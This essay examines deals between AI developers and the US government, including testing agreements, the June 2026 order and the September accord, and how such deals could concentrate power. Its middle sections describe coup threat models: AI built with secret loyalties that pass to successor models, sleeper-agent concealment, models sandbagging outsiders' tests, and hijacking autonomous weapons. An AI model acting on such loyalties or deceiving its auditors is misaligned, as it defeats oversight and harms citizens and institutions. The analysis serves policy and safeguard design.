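# Deals between AI developers and governments, and the risk that they concentrate power

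## What AI developers and governments can offer each other

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments now negotiate with them over the testing, sale and military use of those systems. In the United States, home to most of the leading companies, the talks have produced testing agreements, classified military agreements and, in September 2026, an accord signed by the president and six executives. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and some of the texts are secret. They affect power as well as safety, because a deal that suits both a company and an administration can make both harder for others to restrain.

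### The parties

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), ranks five developers highest by compute, the specialised chips used to train and run models: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and all five probably used less than half. These are rough estimates, especially for Google and Meta, which also use chips to serve cloud customers and to recommend posts and advertisements.

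The companies' share of the world's compute is under half, but that may not last. If the top two held 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip supply could slow the growth. Spending has risen so far. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

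Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use from such companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

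The lead in quality is much smaller. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones. An October measurement put the gap at six to seven months on cybersecurity. So a handful of companies dominate in scale and income, but others can match a given capability within a year.

On the government side, developers deal with executive agencies. Their main contact is a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI reached testing agreements with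 OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on compute in a little over two hours. The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also deal with developers and have far more resources than CAISI.

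Congress has mostly asked questions. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats objected in August 2026 to the administration's lack of clarity on AI governance, and that members asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Courts can undo what an agency does to a company that refuses its terms. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that on August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for entities tied to foreign adversaries. The judge paused the ruling for a week to allow an appeal.

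Other governments' access to models before release depends on what the US government permits. The Trump administration asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed itself in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The public usually has no say in these deals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) describes the June 2026 order under which the White House drew up a framework for vetting new models. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the framework's details only to companies that might take part.

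### What each side can give

| From | Offer | What the other side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Early access to models | Officials see dangerous capabilities before criminals or rival states can use them |
| Developers | Help with testing | A small agency borrows the developer's engineers, tools and records |
| Developers | Military and intelligence use | Abilities that the state cannot easily build for itself |
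| Developers | Shares or revenue | Income for the public (OpenAI has proposed a stake), sometimes with a vote |
| Developers | Restraint: delaying or withholding a model | Time to prepare defences and rules |
| State | Electricity and building permits | Data centres that open sooner |
| State | Contracts | Steady income and a reputation for reliability |
| State | Protection from spies | Help in guarding model files and trade secrets |
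| State | Preemption: a national law that overrides state or regional laws on the same subject | One set of rules instead of dozens |
| State | Liability relief | Fewer or cheaper lawsuits |
| State | Tolerance under competition law | Mergers and exclusive partnerships without a court fight |
| State | Export permission | Foreign customers for chips, models and computing services |

Governments and developers already do some of these things for each other, though rarely as part of a visible trade. In the June order, the administration promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In September the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times and other publishers, the first time the federal government had formally weighed in on copyright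 litigation over AI training. Nothing public shows that OpenAI gave anything in return.

Restraint is the hardest item to value because outsiders cannot easily tell what a company would have done anyway. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September accord, and the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps in the accord, as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes.

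The government's offers also differ in who can deliver them. Preempting state laws and granting lasting liability relief generally require an act of Congress, so an administration can only promise to push for them. The executive largely controls contracts, export licences and decisions not to bring competition cases. It can often grant or withdraw these quickly and with little public debate, which makes them useful in negotiations but hard to oversee.

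Nearly everything each side can offer also gives it a way to harm the other. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort dealings between states and AI firms by whether each side's actions strengthen or weaken the other. A government that can speed up a company's access to chips and energy can also cut off that access. A company that can strengthen an army can refuse to do so, or can threaten to move to a country with looser rules.

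### How the alternative to a deal shapes its terms

Threats of this kind work through the outside option, which is what a party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a deal that lets an agency use a developer's model would be worth $100 million a year to the two combined. Without it, the developer could earn $40 million a year from other customers, and the agency could get $20 million a year of value from a weaker model. The deal therefore creates a gain of $40 million a year (100 − 40 − 20). If the two bargain equally well, they split that gain evenly, as in the mathematician John Nash's standard 1950 solution. The developer ends up with $60 million a year (40 + 20) and the agency with $40 million (20 + 20).

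If the agency scares off the developer's other customers, the developer's alternative drops from 40 to 10. The deal is still worth 100, but the gain over no deal is now 70. Each side gets half of that gain, 35, on top of its alternative, so the developer gets 45 and the agency 55. In general, the developer's share is (V + d − g)/2, where V is the value of the deal and d and g are the values of the developer's and the government's alternatives. Each dollar the developer's alternative loses therefore shifts 50 cents of the deal from the developer to the agency, even though the agency offers nothing new.

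Game theorists also use a model that gives alternatives less weight. The parties trade offers, and a threat to walk out matters only if leaving would be better than staying. Equal bargainers would then split the 100 evenly. Because the developer's 50 is better than an alternative worth either 40 or 10, reducing that alternative would not change the split. The first calculation is the better guide when the damage starts during the talks, as it does when a blacklisting immediately drives customers away.

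The Anthropic case looks like that. The company had insisted that its models not be used for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Existing contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk, but Anthropic could survive losing them because its annualised revenue was about $30 billion by the end of March 2026. The label threatened to do more damage by shutting its products out of the whole defence contracting system, including sales to firms that supply the Pentagon. The court ruled the label unlawful, which improved Anthropic's outside option again.

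Pending laws have a similar effect. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access to models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. As the bill becomes more likely to pass, a developer should be willing to concede more in a voluntary deal now, because its alternative to a deal gets worse. Governments also have alternatives, since they can turn to several competing developers or use open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading models. If the market shrank to one or two suppliers, governments would have less bargaining power.

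### Deals, laws, contracts and lobbying

In a negotiated deal, each side gives something in return for what the other gives, and the terms settle a matter of public policy. The deal is a technocratic bargain when executives, officials and experts mainly set those terms and legislatures and voters have little say. "Technocratic" can be meant favorably, as when Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan "technocratic experts" to make policy that serves the public.

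A law, by contrast, binds everyone it covers, including those who never consented, and courts enforce it. The September accord is a deal that could become law. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the audit findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court would enforce it. But its text suggests that these steps may later belong in "laws and regulations". If Congress acted on that suggestion, the largest companies would have helped draft the rules for themselves and for every smaller competitor.

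Google and OpenAI have agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Unlike the terms of an ordinary purchase, the conditions of use in such an agreement can decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance or for choosing targets. Citizens would expect a say in that, but they cannot judge the conditions because the agreements' full text is not public, as MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* points out.

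Lobbying is a request without a promise in return. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which appears to be lobbying for a cause that many safety advocates share. But OpenAI also has a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI. The request would have been part of a deal if OpenAI had made continued access to its models depend on the funding, though there is no sign that it did.

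### What a deal can do to those outside it

Two parties will sign a deal if it leaves both better off than their alternatives would, even if it harms others. In the first version of the example, the developer and the agency shared a gain of 40. Suppose the same deal leaves rival companies and ordinary citizens 60 worse off, through lost sales, higher prices or surveillance. The two would still sign, although society as a whole would lose 20. A deal can also benefit outsiders. For example, a test that detects a model's ability to design weapons protects people who have never heard of the agreement.

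Twenty-eight organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made a complaint of this kind about the secret vetting framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of it. But they argued that a framework only the largest companies could see would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and might "enable regulatory capture" and entrench the largest labs' models. This is a prediction, and the letter names no company that has already been harmed. It is plausible, though, because a developer that knows the test in advance can build for it.

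Both of the letter's terms describe ways in which power becomes hard to challenge. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the likelihood that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. On this definition, power is concentrated when a small group can make major decisions that others cannot block or reverse. The concentration is economic when the decisions concern production, prices, investment or access to a resource such as compute, and political when they concern law, force, surveillance or public spending. Market share alone is not enough to determine how concentrated power is, because five cloud companies that compete hard for customers may have less power than one smaller supplier that nobody can replace.

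Economic power can quickly turn into political power. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer gives the example of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage in Crimea for a drone strike on Russian naval assets, Musk refused, and the Pentagon could not change the decision.

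Entrenchment means making a distribution of power hard to undo, even when most people come to want it changed. A government agency contributes to entrenchment when it builds its daily work around one company's model. Lawmakers also contribute when they make the largest companies' internal procedures the legal minimum for everyone.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. CAISI shows how hard it can be to recognise. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally, and critics fear that officials will mute its findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Reporting to the White House is political control, and it becomes capture only if the White House defers to the companies. CAISI's published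 duties conflict more directly. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is supposed to evaluate American models for security risks and also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An alarming public finding about an American model would give foreign regulators a strong argument for restricting it.

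Scholars disagree about which side these deals favour. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) argues that AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship as zero-sum, since subsidies and military tools can make a state and its companies stronger together. Bremmer thinks the more dangerous outcome is a fusion of the two, in which public institutions come to serve a narrow technological elite. If Bremmer is right, a deal can look balanced between its signatories and still concentrate power, because the losses fall on people outside the deal.

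## The case that AI could concentrate power in a few hands

A deal may harm outsiders in ordinary ways, such as by raising prices or making a regulator more lenient. Some researchers fear a much larger harm, that a small group could come to run a country without needing anyone else's cooperation. Their argument has four premises.

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to cooperate with them, and those people could refuse.
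2. Advanced AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. Only a few people will have access to the best AI.
4. Elections, courts, legislatures and the press will then be too weak to restrain those few.

History supports the claim about cooperation, and today's market gives some support to the claim about access. The conclusion depends on two forecasts: that AI will replace most workers, and that the usual checks will then fail.

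### Replacing the people on whom power depends

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders, clerks to process paperwork and workers to keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but that mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Large projects also need many people. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

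The need for soldiers' cooperation protects against coups less than it seems to. Some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. By the same logic, machines could make a coup possible before an army had automated everything.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that could outperform top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and control robots that do a soldier's job. In April 2025 they wrote that this was far beyond existing systems, though many researchers and executives thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They estimate that if AI systems in 2030 need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work, companies could run 1 to 10 billion copies at once. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work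 of 5 to 50 billion people. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the assumption about how much computation the systems will need.

Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In an older survey that Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap mostly shows how much the answers depended on the wording.

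Hadshar accepts that the argument depends on further progress in AI. In a later interview, Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its current level forever, the concern would be moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before in history. A faster way to turn money into labour would change this. A billionaire today cannot simply hire a million obedient employees, because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. The main limit on AI workers is compute, and an owner can buy more of it with the money the workers earn.

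A few cloud companies already own most AI compute, and developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects access to narrow further because training costs may exceed what most companies can pay, a company whose AI can do AI research may get far ahead of its rivals, and a government may merge the leading projects to protect them from spies. Training costs have risen, but the runaway lead and the forced merger are still predictions. A merger would itself be a deal between AI developers and a government.

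### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. They call such systems "singularly loyal", meaning that developers have trained them to put that person's instructions first.

Their military example begins during a crisis with a rival power. Officials buy AI-controlled robots in a hurry, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. No one needs to be planning a coup at this point. Later, the robots carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

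This gap is hard to close by writing better instructions. A head of state does have authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law requires. Human officers face the same problem, but they would resolve it in different ways, while thousands of copies of one model would probably all resolve it the same way.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of a company's researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive tells them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model then helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Some generations later, the company's models are designing or running military systems, and every copy has the same secret loyalty.

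Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, which shows that a basic version of such deception is possible. But in April 2025, Forethought described it as easy to discover and thought it would be very hard to slip into a prominent model unnoticed. The forecast is that automation will remove the colleagues who would notice. Detection will also improve, so the risk depends heavily on whether outside auditors have AI as good as the company's and can see the company's training data. Nobody yet knows whether concealment or detection will have the advantage.

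Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A company or government might, for sound safety reasons, withhold a model that is good at hacking or weapons design. The company's chief executive could still demand unrestricted use for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could do the same in the name of national security. If AI systems had replaced most of the staff, few other people would know what the model could do.

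These risk factors can make one another worse. AI systems that do research and openly obey a leader can build secret loyalties into other models, and exclusive access to better AI makes those loyalties harder for others to find. A secretly loyal model can also underperform on purpose in outsiders' tests, so that only the people it serves know its real abilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate this with a fictional "Project Prometheus", in which the US government lawfully puts all frontier AI development under one director. The director replaces the human researchers with AI systems, then has those systems put a secret loyalty into everything they design, including the army's drones.

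Once an army had deployed autonomous weapons widely, someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could disable or take over many of them at once. Even without an automated army, someone with automated factories could build a force in secret. An elected leader could also gain power more slowly, by using cheap AI labour to apply the government's legal powers selectively against opponents. Governments rarely use some of these powers to the full because they lack staff.

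### Elections that matter less

In Hadshar's account, power can become concentrated while every familiar institution keeps operating. Parties still nominate candidates, but they rely on AI systems supplied by large technology companies and biased towards the candidates those companies like. The candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments to a public that no longer has jobs. Voters get richer and have little reason to object. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy, investment and what people see in the news.

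According to 80,000 Hours, AI could concentrate power in three ways: deliberate power grabs, wealth so great that its owners can influence or bypass governments, and "epistemic interference", which means damage to people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. The damage might be deliberate, as in a campaign to mislead legislators, or it might come from change too fast for anyone to follow. Hadshar worries most about combinations, in which money buys political influence, that influence protects the money, and the public is too confused to stop either.

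Hadshar's main example starts with an agreement between the state and the industry. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it places all US AI development under "Project Fortress", a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies produce most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of US AI compute, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the president drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to.

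Parts of this argument describe things that already happen. Wealth buys some political influence, and companies advise the governments that regulate them. There is less evidence for the extreme outcome. No company earns even 1% of the world's income today, so a company would have to increase its share more than fiftyfold to earn more than everyone else combined. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied part of the account. It matters a great deal to the argument, because people who understood what was happening would have strong reasons to stop it.

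### A state too strong or too weak

Both accounts so far describe too much power in one place. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adds a second danger, a state too weak to govern. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Its framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, because state and society both keep trying to gain power and new technology can suddenly help one of them.

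AI could strengthen the state by making surveillance and enforcement very cheap. Bullock and colleagues give an example from 2022, when the US road safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers. They do it all the time at empty junctions, and police usually ignore it. A machine that recorded every offence would remove that discretion, and laws that people tolerate because officials apply them loosely could become oppressive.

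AI can also concentrate power inside a government agency. A caseworker can notice special circumstances, delay a cruel instruction or tell a newspaper about it. If one AI system handles every case instead, whoever sets its rules controls every decision. Bullock and colleagues conclude that control will become centralised unless designers build in ways for many people to influence the system.

The state could also end up too weak. If companies, criminals and private citizens adopt AGI faster than public agencies do, they could hide money in structures too complex for investigators to understand, create false identities, or generate more activity than regulators can follow. Citizens might then stop trusting a government that cannot protect them.

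The historical half of this argument is an interpretation of several centuries of evidence, and the half about AGI is a projection from it. The corridor is still useful for judging deals, because a government can be too weak in one area and too strong in another at the same time. CAISI's small budget for testing the world's leading models looks like weakness, but the same government would be dangerously strong if its army had AI that obeyed only the president.

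### Power that already exists

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the companies already dominating computing are using AI to extend their hold. In 2023 newcomers seemed ready to disrupt the market, but two years later the leading companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. Building ever larger models favours whoever already has the data, chips and money. Governments reduce the companies' risks with subsidies and long-term public contracts, and the cloud companies can profit from building data centres even if the AI boom fails.

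AI Now argues that talk of superhuman AI is part of the problem, because the story of an imminent, inevitable AGI is convenient for the companies that say they are building it. It says competition law and workers' rights look like distractions if AGI is about to arrive and China may build it first. AI Now would rather examine how employers, welfare offices and immigration authorities already use automated systems on people who cannot opt out.

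Some of AI Now's report has held up poorly. AI Now called AI a bubble and saw no profitable uses even on the horizon, yet Anthropic alone now takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, which is revenue rather than profit but shows that customers clearly want the product. The claim about market structure has held up much better, as the figures on ownership of compute show, and it does not depend on whether AI is a bubble. If AI disappoints, the coup scenarios lose their main premise and AI Now's complaint about subsidies becomes more pressing, but if AI succeeds, the firms that AI Now already considers too powerful will own much of what the coup scenarios require.

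### How a lawful deal could contribute

A partnership between a developer and a government could create each of the three risk factors without anyone breaking a law. For example, an agency could end up with an AI workforce that obeys one leader. It might start by buying AI assistants for routine work. The developer's terms forbid some uses, and officials reasonably object that nobody elected the developer. The next contract therefore allows any lawful use, and the developer removes the model's refusals. Government lawyers decide what counts as lawful until a court rules otherwise. Meanwhile, the agency doesn't replace staff who retire. Eventually, a few officials direct an AI system that does what they ask, in place of hundreds of people who could have objected.

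The quarrel over the developer's terms has a real counterpart in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the replacement of a whole agency's staff has no real counterpart.

A contract could also make this outcome less likely by requiring the model to put the law above any official's order. Neither the agency nor the company could drop such a term alone, so it would be harder to remove than a company policy or an internal government rule. They could still agree to drop it if both stood to gain.

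A contract can make a secret loyalty easier to hide. An army might pick a single supplier because its model is the best available. Secrecy rules would then limit who may inspect the system, and trade-secret clauses would keep the training data even from some of those people. Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself. A better deal would give independent inspectors the training data and access to the model's internal workings, because inspectors who only talked to the finished model could easily miss a loyalty that its makers had trained it to conceal. An army that bought from several developers could also use their models to check one another.

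Exclusive access could come about through a series of sensible safety decisions. In one scenario, a developer finds that its new model is dangerously good at hacking and decides not to release it. It shows the model to a government agency, which asks for time to prepare defences. Security officials limit access to people with clearance. The developer keeps using the model for its own research and builds a better one, which it and the government handle in the same way. A handful of executives and officials now have tools that no legislator, judge or journalist has seen.

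But even fewer people would have known if the developer had told no one. Testing agreements at least mean that a company is no longer alone in knowing about its own models. Whether they protect anyone else depends on how widely that knowledge is shared beyond the executive branch, and the White House's decision to show its vetting framework only to prospective participants is a bad sign. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing such information and access with legislators from all major parties and with outside auditors, among other safeguards.

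### Would anyone let this happen?

Most powerful people, including senators, judges, generals, rival executives and billionaires, would lose a lot if a small group took over, and in a democracy so would voters. Hadshar treats this as one of the best reasons for hope. Fear of the technology may also help, because anyone planning to seize power with AI has to consider that they might lose control of it.

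People who share an interest in preventing concentration may still fail to act together, because each step toward it can benefit some of the people whom the whole process would ruin. For example, a governor might get a data centre, a general better drones, and a rival executive a seat on the council. People may also compete for power because they expect others to, and Hadshar warns that publicising the danger could trigger such competition. The objection is strongest against an open, sudden seizure of power and much weaker against a gradual one, in which no single event would prompt people to resist.

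### How far behind are the rivals?

Another objection is that no one can keep the best AI to themselves for long, because open-weight models have followed the leaders closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

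The record since 2024 shows no leader pulling away. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag seems somewhat longer in hacking, which matters more for a coup. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

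These figures are good evidence that no developer has a runaway lead in the models it sells, but weaker evidence about its unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer used a model internally for three months before release, a rival that matched it three months after release would be about six months behind the developer.

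A short lead could also come to matter more. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as 30 months do now. Followers might speed up too, which could shrink the lead, but whether they could keep up would depend partly on having enough chips to run their models. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the model lets other companies run it on their own machines, but a few owners still hold most of the world's AI chips.

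Wide access to AI models is a good reason to doubt, at least for now, that one company alone will have superhuman AI. It does little to prevent power from being concentrated within a state. If an army's drones obey only the president, giving every citizen a free model does not give the legislature any control over the drones. Wide access also lets criminals use the same models that help keep large companies in check, and those criminals could help push a country toward the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order.

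### When the remedy concentrates power

Measures against concentration can also backfire. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stronger government oversight, which makes it harder for a company's executives to seize power but easier for officials. Oversight gives officials knowledge of the best models, influence over who may use them and, eventually, perhaps control of them. Shielding companies from the state instead makes it easier for executives to seize power.

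In reply, Hadshar favours measures that would be hard to abuse, such as audits for hidden loyalties and public information about what AI systems can do and who is using them. An inspector who can only look and report gains much less power than an official who can give orders. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because someone must still have the authority to act on the reports. Spreading that authority among a legislature, the courts and several agencies lowers the risk of abuse but slows decisions.

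The dilemma is most acute for a single national AI project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that such a project could relieve the pressure to race and protect models better against theft, but it would also leave no independent developer able to check its work. They advise governments to centralise AI development only if they need to do so to reduce other risks, and in that case to prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation.

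## The case for a close partnership between developers and the state

Supporters of a close partnership argue that AI companies and the government need each other. American companies built the leading AI models mostly with private money and little direct help from the state. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) argues that this approach is reaching its limits. It says the companies now need electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and only the government can provide these or make them easier to get. The government needs the companies' help to use AI in defence and to understand the technology's risks. Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins both worked on technology policy in Joe Biden's White House. Their essay, published in Foreign Affairs, discloses that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic.

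### What each side would contribute

The companies' most pressing need is electricity. Anthropic estimated that AI alone would require 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply in the United States by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. That figure deserves some caution, because Anthropic gains if officials believe it and one of the two people who repeat it advises the company. But there is other evidence of a shortage. Amazon's chief executive has called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI progress, and the United States added almost no net generating capacity between 2005 and 2020. China now produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

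Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for the new electricity supply and the government to cut the delays in environmental assessment and grid connection. Otherwise, they expect developers to build in places like the Gulf states, where a host government unhappy with American policy could switch off the data centres.

They want the government to welcome AI researchers from abroad. They cite a Georgetown University study of the years 2010 to 2021, in which immigrants made up 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States, and they criticise the Trump administration for announcing a $100,000 fee on applications for the main skilled-worker visa. Their main security worry is the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, because a thief who copies them skips the cost of training. Intelligence agencies could warn companies about foreign hackers and help vet staff,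 and companies doing national security work would have to meet strict standards, like other defence contractors.

In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt their models. Buchanan and Collins compare AI with the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany first learned to use well. The companies would also teach officials how reliably AI systems follow instructions, which jobs they can take over, and whether they help attackers more than defenders. Officials may soon have to decide, perhaps very quickly, whether to restrict a dangerous technology or support millions of people who have lost their jobs. An official who knows little about AI would have to take a company's word for what it can do.

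The best reason to think that a partnership could spread power instead of concentrating it is that a state cannot restrain the leading companies if it does not understand them. Buchanan and Collins also support limits on the state, such as the safeguards against domestic surveillance in a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. They list "acute concentration of economic power" among AI's possible harms but do not discuss whether their bargain could add to it.

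Their preferred model is the American railways of the 1800s. Private companies did most of the planning and construction, while the government provided laws, permits and safety rules for brakes and couplings. The collaboration "was not perfect, but it worked", they write. But it took legislation to limit the owners' power and make the railways safer. Congress created a federal railway regulator only in 1887, after years of complaints that the companies charged favoured customers less. It did not require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, some twenty years after inventors had patented both, and coupling cars by hand maimed thousands of workers in the meantime.

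### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump put part of such a bargain into practice with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

In section 1, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and promised to work with industry. Section 2, on defence against hackers, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian computer systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could voluntarily coordinate on finding software flaws and releasing fixes. Homeland Security was to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most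 capable AI models where appropriate.

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up testing of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". These partners, which the developer and the government choose together, get access before the public. Because the benchmarks measure only hacking ability, a model that is dangerous in another way, such as by helping to design a biological virus, might not qualify.

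The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created one by executive order without a new law or an existing statute to rely on, and the order cites none. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that developers still control when they release a model, but warned clients that the voluntary terms could be added to procurement standards and contracts.

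Under section 4 of the order, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer that thought an agency had mishandled its model would have to sue under another law.

The White House declared the testing framework complete on August 3 but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the administration to keep the rest of the framework secret. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

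By then, events had cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement was. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these steps as a licensing regime that Congress has not authorized. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, had reached much the same view by late June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

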